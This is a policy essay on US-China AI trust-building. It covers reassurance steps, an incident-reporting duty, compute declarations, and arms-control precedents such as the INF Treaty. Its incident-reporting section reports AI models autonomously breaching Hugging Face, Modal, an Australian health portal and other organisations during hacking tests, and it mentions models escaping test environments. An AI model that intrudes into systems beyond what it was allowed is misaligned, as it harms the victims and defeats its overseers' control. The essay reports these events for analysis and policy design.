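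McManus and her co-authors start from a game much like Kydd's, but they fix the size of the first step, so no cooperative state will take it if trust is very low. Kydd avoids this result by making the first step smaller when trust is lower, though at very low trust the range of useful sizes is too narrow for most real policies to fall within it.

They then vary the first step's "independence", the share of a state's payoff that does not depend on what its rival does. Arms cuts have low independence because disarming alone is dangerous, while a change in welfare policy has high independence because its results at home are much the same whatever a foreign government does.

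The payoffs from Kydd's game show how a state can gain from reforming even when it is certain that its rival will take advantage. Suppose a cooperative state values a domestic reform at 2 for its own sake and the status quo at 1. Let *b* be the independent share of its payoff, meaning the share that its rival's behaviour doesn't affect. Reforming gives 2*b* − (1 − *b*), because the rival's behaviour lowers the state's payoff by 1 on the remaining share. Keeping the status quo gives *b*, so reforming is better whenever *b* is above one half. McManus and her co-authors use slightly different payoffs in their example and get a threshold of 0.45.

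Above the threshold, a cooperative state will make a reform of any size even if it has no trust in its rival, so it does not need to start with a small one.

The history gives this some support. In 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, from internal exile. Secretary of State George Shultz later wrote that the release had impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. A senior CIA analyst recalled that after the party conference and reshuffle of 1988, nobody could plausibly call the changes mere talk. But Gorbachev was also making concessions on missiles in those years, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with Reagan to eliminate a whole class of them. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the reforms from that of the arms control.

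McManus and her co-authors also describe a case in which only one side moved at first. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, Washington suspected him of communist sympathies and withheld recognition and aid. Park cracked down on communists and reorganised the economy anyway, and President Kennedy received him at the White House before the end of the year. In their model, moving alone works only if the side that does so already trusts the other a fair amount. Park was confident that Washington would support an anti-communist government. Neither Washington nor Beijing has that confidence in the other on AI.

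A domestic step also has to appeal less to exploitative states than to cooperative ones, or it reveals nothing. That condition is hard to meet with AI. Suppose a government makes its companies test models for help with biological weapons. The tests protect its own citizens whatever other governments do, so it can easily require them alone. But an exploitative government fears terrorists too. If 90% of cooperative governments and 80% of exploitative ones would require such tests (invented figures), then seeing a rival require them should raise trust from 0.20 to only about 0.22.

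A law barring a country's own armed forces from fielding certain AI weapons might distinguish the two kinds of government much better. If 60% of cooperative governments and 10% of exploitative ones would pass it, trust would rise from 0.20 to 0.60. But how much that law would hurt the country depends heavily on whether its rival fields the same weapons, so the fear of being cheated returns. The domestic steps that would reveal the most about the AI rivalry are often the ones whose effects depend most on what the rival does.

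### Exchange without bargaining

The American debate in 2026 was partly about whether talks with China should involve trading steps at all. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, regardless of what the other does. The two would meet to compare methods, such as how to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now.

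Sheehan accepts that some of this knowledge could also make a rival's models more capable. He would still share a technique, even with an adversary, if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, take a similar view but are stricter about conditions. They argue that neither side should adopt a safety measure only because the other has agreed to. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. By their account, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce that policy, but each had its own reasons for following it.

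That account of the statement is fair, and it also explains why the statement was such weak evidence of good faith. A government that does what it would have done anyway has not shown that it will keep a promise when doing so hurts its interests. China-US Focus also notes that parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce.

Sheehan wants confidence in how well the other side understands the technology and its risks, and thinks that long technical conversations tend to show who has done the work. This seems right and useful, because a government that has never tested for a danger is unlikely to keep a promise to control it, however sincere. But a government can understand a risk perfectly and still plan to cheat, and Sheehan does not claim that parallel action reveals intentions.

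Parallel action could reveal more about good faith if each government made a public commitment and then had to keep it at a bad moment. Suppose Washington promised to disclose every serious AI accident within a month, and the next one embarrassed a leading American company just before an election. Publishing on time would be evidence that Washington keeps its word when doing so is inconvenient. It would be weaker evidence that Washington would honor a compute limit, where breaking a promise could bring a military advantage.

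MacCarthy and Schonander leave room for red lines and release restrictions later, once confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. It is less clear how exchange alone would produce that trust.

### Pressure first, constraints later

MacCarthy and Schonander describe McGuire as wanting the dialogue to aim at limits on both countries. McGuire is more cautious in his own article, written before the May summit. He wants limits eventually, but argues that no effective agreement is possible while China thinks it can catch up. For now, he recommends talks confined to safety, combined with much tighter export controls.

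McGuire puts China about eight months behind the United States and thinks tighter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. Beijing would then see American AI as a serious danger and accept limits on both sides, including modest ones on the United States. It would comply for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

Such an agreement might hold, but Washington would learn little from it about Beijing's good faith, because states acting in good faith and in bad faith both comply when cheating is too dangerous. Compliance would also depend on the United States keeping its lead. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley in July at how close Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the best American models.

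A cooperative American government might tighten controls to gain the leverage for a fair agreement, and an exploitative one might tighten them to dominate. Chinese officials would see the same policy in both cases.

### Proposals for trading steps

Bargaining can begin between governments that do not trust each other. The American and Soviet governments did it in 1963 and again in the 1980s. What they could not do was rely on promises whose breach they had no way of detecting. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) rests its case on shared self-interest, arguing that both governments would suffer if people lost control of a frontier model. It proposed five results for the September talks:

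- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing development;
- a working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint commitment to publish research on aligning and controlling AI models;
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

The September summit produced an incident channel and a rough date for more talks, which are versions of the least demanding items. The definition would have been more valuable for a phased agreement, because the parties need one before they can write a condition for moving to the next phase.

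The Center for American Progress argues that publishing research could benefit the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might use the work to make their open-weight models safer. The research commitment is therefore a good step to take alone. But it is a poor test of the other side's good faith, because nobody outside a laboratory can see what the laboratory has decided not to publish.

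On 30 August, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said that the United States must show that its rules bind its own AI companies before "substantive" talks could begin, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). In a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, the account asked Washington to investigate those companies and subject them to outside audits, and asked both sides to separate real security threats from mere technological competition.

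This amounts to asking the United States to begin with a domestic step, and the reasoning of McManus and her co-authors gives that request some support. Washington has its own reasons to audit American companies, and a rival could not easily exploit the audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already largely met the demand. It points to federal restrictions on releasing some American models and to an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028.

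Those measures suggest that American authorities can make AI companies obey rules, but they are weaker evidence of good faith. Illinois legislators did not pass an audit law to reassure China, and the law is weak evidence of whether a future president would honour a compute limit. The federal restrictions are also hard for China to judge, because the administration has kept its framework for reviewing models secret.

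A government can ask the other side to go first as a way to avoid acting itself. If the Chinese government had wanted its demand to work as a test, it would have named the step it would take once Washington complied.

Equal steps may not be equally hard for the two governments. In *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations*, Freeman (2025) lists unilateral steps that each could take and estimates how politically difficult they would be. She rates seeking an agreement on military AI as hard for Washington, and seeking talks on guidelines for it as easy for Beijing. Freeman notes that the stronger party usually moves first. She favours politically easy steps, many of which need little more than a leader's statement. These may well lower tension, but by the previous section's calculation they would be weak evidence of good faith.

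Washington's official position has borrowed from both approaches. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, in his speech before the Shenzhen summit, said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", but the AI work he described was mostly an exchange of good practice.

### Keeping chips out of the talks

Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls on AI chips out of the safety talks, though they disagree about much else. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would loosen the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures.

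Part of the case comes from the 2024 Geneva meeting. Singer recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted the chip controls lifted. Once chips are open to negotiation, they can easily dominate the meeting.

Sheehan adds that safety needs sustained effort, and that a government which treats it as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If Beijing tightened its safety rules to obtain chips, Washington would learn how much Beijing wanted chips, but almost nothing about how it would behave once it had them. The trade would also be lopsided, because Beijing could quickly repeal a safety rule and keep using the delivered chips for years.

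The journalist Sebastian Mallaby disagrees. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him calling the export controls "an act of aggression". He argues that Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, since they did not stop China from building powerful AI. The same article quotes the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who warns that openly denying technology to China will make technical safety talks harder. Keeping chips off the agenda does not stop Chinese officials from thinking about them. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

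Washington did the opposite just before the Shenzhen summit, but Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said competition would not affect it. So a dispute over chips need not block a general statement of principle, though such a statement is much easier to agree on than a binding limit.

For a first phase, the case for separation seems stronger because it makes each side's conduct on safety easier to interpret. Separation becomes hard to maintain if the main phase is a limit on compute. Beijing would then be promising to restrict how it uses chips that Washington was already trying to stop it from buying, and the negotiators would have to discuss both the limit and the restrictions on purchases.

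## Incident reporting as a first step

Incident reporting is probably the step the American and Chinese governments could take together soonest, because they have already agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. To test good faith, they would have to add a duty to report, defined precisely enough that each could tell when the other had failed to report.

### What a reporting duty must specify

The governments would have to agree on which incidents to report. A duty to report "serious" incidents is hard to test, because the government that must report also decides what is serious. A definition based on facts works better. For example, it could cover any case in which an AI model enters a computer system outside its developer's control without the owner's permission. Engineers in Shanghai and San Francisco would probably classify the same log file in the same way. The definition could also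 cover the theft of a frontier model's parameters, or an AI system firing a weapon without a human order.

A reporting deadline needs a defined starting point, because a developer may discover in September what its model did in June, and its government may hear of it later still. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An international agreement could also count from the developer's discovery, which would oblige each government to make its companies report to it. If the deadline ran only from when the government found out, a government could avoid it by not asking its companies about incidents.

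The first notice can be short, covering when the incident happened, what kind of system the model entered, what it did there and whether the developer has stopped it. Investigators usually learn more later, so the duty to report should include updates. The notice should go to a named office with staff on call day and night, and that office should have to acknowledge receiving it.

Governments will also insist on withholding some details. They could reasonably leave out the flaw the model exploited, the model's design and perhaps the victim's name, but they would have to include the date and type of event so that the other side can match the report with what it already knows.

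### Testing a silence

If Beijing sent no incident reports for a year, Washington could not tell from that alone whether Chinese developers had had no incidents or Beijing had hidden them.

A partial remedy is to require a statement every month, even when there is nothing to report. Similarly, members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange annual forms on which a government can state that it has nothing to declare. A government can easily write a false statement, but later evidence can contradict it, whereas a missing message may only be an oversight.

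The test depends on incidents that the other side learns of independently. A victim may publish its logs, a security company may trace an attack, or an intelligence service may intercept a message. Washington could keep such a discovery secret until the deadline had passed, then check whether Beijing had reported the incident.

Suppose Washington would discover 30% of Chinese incidents on its own, and Beijing hides five. Each has a 70% chance of staying hidden, so if discoveries are independent, the chance that all five stay hidden is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Washington would therefore catch Beijing at least once about 83% of the time, even though it would miss most incidents. In general, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the discovery rate and *n* is the number of hidden incidents.

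| Incidents hidden | Chance of at least one discovery at a 10% rate | At a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

These figures are too optimistic if the discoveries depend on each other. If all of Washington's information came from one informant, who had a 30% chance of seeing the files, Washington would discover all five incidents or none, so its chance of catching Beijing would be only 30%.

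Beijing could also guess which incidents will become public. An attack on a foreign company may well do so, while a model that escapes its controls inside a military laboratory probably won't. By reporting the first kind and hiding the second, Beijing could build a perfect record. The test works only if a government cannot predict which of its hidden incidents the other side will find.

An honest government can also fail the test. Suppose Beijing reports every incident it knows about, but its companies conceal one in five from it. If there are five incidents, Washington has about a 27% chance of discovering at least one missing from Beijing's reports. That discovery is only about three times as likely if Beijing hides everything, so it justifies an inquiry but doesn't establish bad faith. Discovering two or more omissions is much stronger evidence, because the probability is 47% if Beijing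 hides everything and about 3% if it is honest.

An accusation may also expose the source behind it. Washington might stay silent to protect an informant, and Beijing would then learn that it can get away with hiding incidents. Evidence from victims and security companies is easier to use because Washington can show it openly.

### How earlier agreements worked

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

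In October 1986, an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic near Bermuda. Gorbachev told Reagan about it within roughly a day and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The prompt report was useful, but the submarine had surfaced where American aircraft could photograph it, so Moscow gave up little by reporting the accident.

*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2024) notes that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches even after it invaded Ukraine. This was reassuring about the risk of an accidental nuclear war, but Russia was keeping its reporting promises while trying to conquer a neighbour, so its reports were a poor guide to its restraint elsewhere.

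The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with dangerous manoeuvres between warships. The two navies exchanged information about collisions and near misses, and their officers met regularly to review them. Dangerous encounters became less common. Both navies were present at every encounter, so neither could deny that one had happened. The agreement built good working habits, but it did not test whether either navy would admit to something the other had missed.

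The Soviet government tried to keep quiet about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced an accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant that morning. In September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a state to notify any other country an accident might affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to send updates as it learns more.

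In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French and German specialists traced it to the region around Russia's southern Urals, where a large plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident at its facilities, and no other government reported one. The levels in Europe were too low to harm health, so whoever released the ruthenium could also have argued that the convention did not require a report. Independent monitoring detected the release, but no one admitted responsibility and governments did not agree that the convention had been breached.

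American officials have often failed to reach their Chinese counterparts during crises. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. The two militaries opened a dedicated telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

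Beijing refused the call in protest, since by then it had nothing left to hide about the balloon. Shoker and her co-authors regard this freedom to withdraw as normal for confidence-building measures. For AI incidents, it is a reason to prefer written notices to telephone calls, because a government can deliver a notice even when its counterpart is too angry to answer the phone.

### Would a government have reported the July attacks?

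On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). By the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026).

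Washington would probably not have reported the Hugging Face attack to Beijing before it became public. The victim was American, so a duty limited to incidents with effects abroad, like the one in the nuclear convention, would not have covered it. It is also unclear when the US government learned that OpenAI's models were responsible. After the attack became public, a report to Beijing could no longer test Washington's candour.

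The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions from Chinese officials. This might have taught both sides a good deal about the danger. But a briefing on an attack that was already public would not have shown whether Washington would report a secret one.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) later reported, on 30 July, that the same models had also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud computing company. If the duty to report ended with the first notice, a rival would have an incomplete report of the incident.

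An incident in Australia better shows what happens across borders. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted government portal for health statistics on 18 June, and the company notified the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long. He also said that the company had sent its warning to a public inbox, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays inside the Australian government.

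Australia is a close American ally. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington and OpenAI would have had even more reason to keep quiet, because Chinese officials might not have believed that an American model had broken in by accident. Yet the two governments most need a channel for this kind of incident, since China might discover the intrusion and mistake it for an American attack.

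The disclosures provide a rough benchmark. By late September the public knew of at least six intrusions by American models. If a country with similar developers could expect five reportable incidents a year, and they happened at random, an honest government would have nothing to report in less than 1% of years. A year without reports would therefore look suspicious even if no one had independently discovered an incident. But Chinese developers may run fewer tests of this kind, or contain them better, so the expected number for China is very uncertain.

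### What the September channel lacks

In his November speech, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He gave no start date, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted. The public description contains much less than the nuclear accident convention does.

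| Term | Nuclear accident convention (1986) | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Which events | Radioactive releases that could affect safety in another country | "Serious" incidents, with no public definition |
| How soon | "Forthwith" | "Promptly", in Bessent's account |
| What the notice contains | Time, place, likely cause, size of the release, and later updates | Nothing public |
| Who receives it | Named contact points, reachable at all hours | Nothing public |
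| What a state may protect | It may give information in confidence | Nothing public |

Before the September summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Each government would decide which of its own incidents met that standard, so it could always withhold an embarrassing one by concluding that it did not threaten national security.

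Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to an alert. According to EconoTimes, he worries that one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Shared rules for responding would reduce that danger, but they would not test either side's honesty.

The channel would test honesty only if the governments filled the gaps in the table and each had some independent way to discover incidents in the other country. They could also keep matching logs of every notice and acknowledgement, so that neither could later claim to have sent a message that never arrived.

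Bessent's wording is also unclear about open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the incident involves a Chinese model, but Beijing and the developer may both be unaware of it. A reasonable rule would make governments responsible only for incidents involving systems that they or their companies operate.

American officials may resist a binding duty. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Before the September talks, Washington had floated asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress. Such exchanges might prevent some attacks, but they would show more about the companies than about either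 government.

### What candour costs

An incident report may help an attacker. For example, a description of how a model escaped its test environment reveals which defences failed, and other laboratories may still rely on them. The parties could withhold the technical details until developers have fixed the flaw, as security researchers often do with ordinary software.

Companies also face lawsuits and investigations. The Center for American Progress reports that US state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A company that expects its notice to become evidence in court will probably call its lawyers before it calls the government, and may miss the deadline as a result.

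A rival can use a government's incident report as propaganda. The CCTV-affiliated account that set conditions for the AI talks in August criticised Anthropic by name. It is unclear how far Anthropic's July disclosure prompted the criticism, but American officials could reasonably expect a similar response if a confidential report leaked, and Chinese officials could expect the same from Washington.

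Shoker and her co-authors argue that a rival is more likely to believe a government that blames an incident on a malfunction if that government has already disclosed a weakness in a military AI system.

Reporting an incident can expose vulnerabilities and lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, which burden cooperative and exploitative governments alike. A report is therefore better evidence of good faith if it reveals something that only an exploitative government needs to hide. For example, the July disclosures revealed what unreleased models could do. A government secretly preparing to break a limit on AI would lose more from such a disclosure than one that meant to comply.

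In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. An honest report would have exposed a biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised not to have. Moscow blamed contaminated meat instead. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year, but many Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and Russia's president did not admit the military's role until 1992.

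Governments can reduce the ordinary deterrents to reporting. Since the 1970s, American aviation authorities have generally waived penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. Similar protection for AI companies would probably bring in more reports, and so would a ban on using the reports in court or in public statements. A government with nothing worse to conceal would then lose little by reporting an accident honestly, while one whose accident would expose a secret programme would still have much to lose.

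## Declaring computing power as a first step

If a government declared its computing power, a rival could start checking the declaration against its data centres at once, whereas a government may go a year without an AI incident to report. The declaration would also give the rival information it needs for the main phase, since nobody can enforce a limit on compute without knowing roughly how many chips exist and who has them.

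### What governments would declare

A full declaration would list AI chips by type and number, the sites that hold them, the owners and users of those sites, and every training run above an agreed size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that declared compute is used as its owner says and checking that nobody has undeclared compute. A test of good faith depends mostly on the search for undeclared compute, because a government that plans to cheat can report accurately on everything it declares and hide the rest.

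| Item declared | Ways to check it from outside | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by type and number | Factory, sales and customs records | Smuggled chips and home-made ones |
| Sites | Satellite images, building permits, local power records | Small or disguised sites |
| Owners and users | Company accounts and contracts | Secret rental deals |
| Large training runs | Almost none without access to the site | Most runs |

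Chips are the easiest item to count because so few companies can make advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Sales records are most useful to Washington for American chips that went to China, and much less useful for chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers, because no foreign seller has a record of those.

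In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think that governments or exporters could introduce these checks in about a year, and that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

Analysts find large sites by their cooling equipment, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes as hard to hide. Satellite images can also expose a false claim. When Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had reached one gigawatt, a satellite image from Epoch AI showed only enough cooling for 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. But even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, according to a warning from Epoch AI quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers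 Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

### How large an undeclared site could be

Analysts commonly use the Nvidia H100 chip as a unit of compute. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW, with about 70 MW going to the chips and the rest to other server and network equipment, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Over a year, that is about 1.3 terawatt-hours, or roughly what 120,000 American homes use. A cluster of newer chips might need 200 MW.

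An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. So 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Some American state laws start to apply to training runs of that size.

Satellite images would probably reveal a site like this, unless someone had gone to great trouble to hide it. National electricity statistics would not, because 150 MW is only about one part in 8,000 of China's generating capacity, based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

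Smaller sites are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100s, though by Teague and colleagues' ratio that many chips would draw 15 MW. A site of that size needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one open analysis, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

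All this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Teague and colleagues found that maintenance would be the worst obstacle to hiding a site on the seabed. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, and technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule under water. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, more likely.

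A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. Ten such sites could do it in about a month if their owner could link them efficiently. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret buildings.

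Power is also a poor guide to how much compute a known site contains. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The site's compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 while its power grew by a factor of 1.7, so a declaration has to name the type of chip.

### Checks that are ready and checks that need research

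Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three depend on technology:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do;
- network taps, which would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work;
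- sensors that measure, for example, power use, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all the activity at a site.

Governments could start using the people-based layers with little preparation. Their reliability is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They may also work better in some countries than in others, since a Chinese engineer who reported a secret military cluster to foreigners would take an enormous risk. The technical layers would not depend on anyone taking such a risk, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

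Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Most other methods need years of research. One of the faster options is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its computations. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as deployable today, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

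If the declaration included serial numbers, inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing from the list, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unlisted chip, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. Sampling would not detect chips at sites the inspectors don't know about.

A first phase could therefore include chip counts and site visits almost immediately. Governments could also declare training runs, but for the first few years they would largely be unable to verify each other's declarations.

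### The Stockholm rules of 1986

European governments went through a similar progression with military exercises, which worried them because an army can use an exercise to prepare an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In September 1981 the Soviet Union announced an exercise near Poland without saying how large it would be, and about 100,000 troops took part. The United States complained, but the Act gave it no right to send inspectors.

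The same 35 states adopted much stricter rules in Stockholm in September 1986. They had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers if it involved at least 17,000 troops. Each November they exchanged calendars of the exercises planned for the following year. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had announced it a year before that calendar was due.

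A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other could not refuse. The state receiving the request had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area by land or air. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The inspected state could keep inspectors out of sensitive military installations, but it could not declare a whole exercise area off limits.

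American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its territory for decades, so admitting them was a real change. But an exercise of 13,000 troops is hard to hide from satellites, and the inspectors mostly confirmed what Moscow had already announced. The rules made a surprise attack harder to prepare and gave both sides practice for the far more intrusive inspections that began the following summer.

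### What the INF inspectors found

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of every missile and launcher, with the coordinates and a diagram of each site. After the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, they updated the lists and spent July and August checking them. American teams visited more than a hundred Soviet sites, and Soviet teams visited about thirty American ones. Once inspectors had named a site, the host country had nine hours to get them there.

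Each country could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The lists caused disputes from the beginning, and the two governments settled most of them by obtaining more evidence or clarifying a rule:

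- Moscow first supplied a photograph of the SS-20, its most important missile in this class, inside its canister. The Americans insisted on seeing the missile itself and received a picture just before the signing.
- In spring 1988 the governments disagreed about whether inspectors could look inside containers too small for a whole missile but large enough for one stage. The US Senate delayed its vote until they had settled the matter in writing.
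- The Soviet list contained 650 SS-20s. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated far more, and some senators argued that Moscow was hiding the rest. The Senate approved the treaty anyway, by 93 votes to 5. Moscow eventually destroyed 654, and no hidden force ever came to light.
- The summer inspections mostly turned up small errors, such as mistakes in site diagrams. Inspectors recorded disagreements in a report that both sides signed, and a joint commission in Geneva handled whatever they could not resolve on the spot.

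The most serious omission became known in 1990, when East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred the missiles before signing and no longer owned them. American officials accused it of having negotiated in bad faith. The treaty survived, and the countries that held the missiles later destroyed them. Hundreds of inspections had missed these missiles because inspectors went only to the sites on the list.

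*Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) argues that Gorbachev accepted such intrusive inspections only because he had already come to trust Reagan. If so, the inspections resulted partly from reassurance and may not have been possible as a first step. The paper also describes officials in Reagan's first term who took even Soviet compliance as a disguise for cheating. No declaration could have changed those officials' minds, because they would have seen even an honest one as a disguise.

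### When openness helps an attacker

Inspections also involve a trade-off between reassurance and secrecy, which political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe. As Lamberth and Scharre summarise the argument in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a rival could use what it learns to gain an advantage in an arms race or a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they will sign nothing, even if both would prefer a limit that they both kept to no limit at all.

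This fear can be well founded. In the 1990s American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services.

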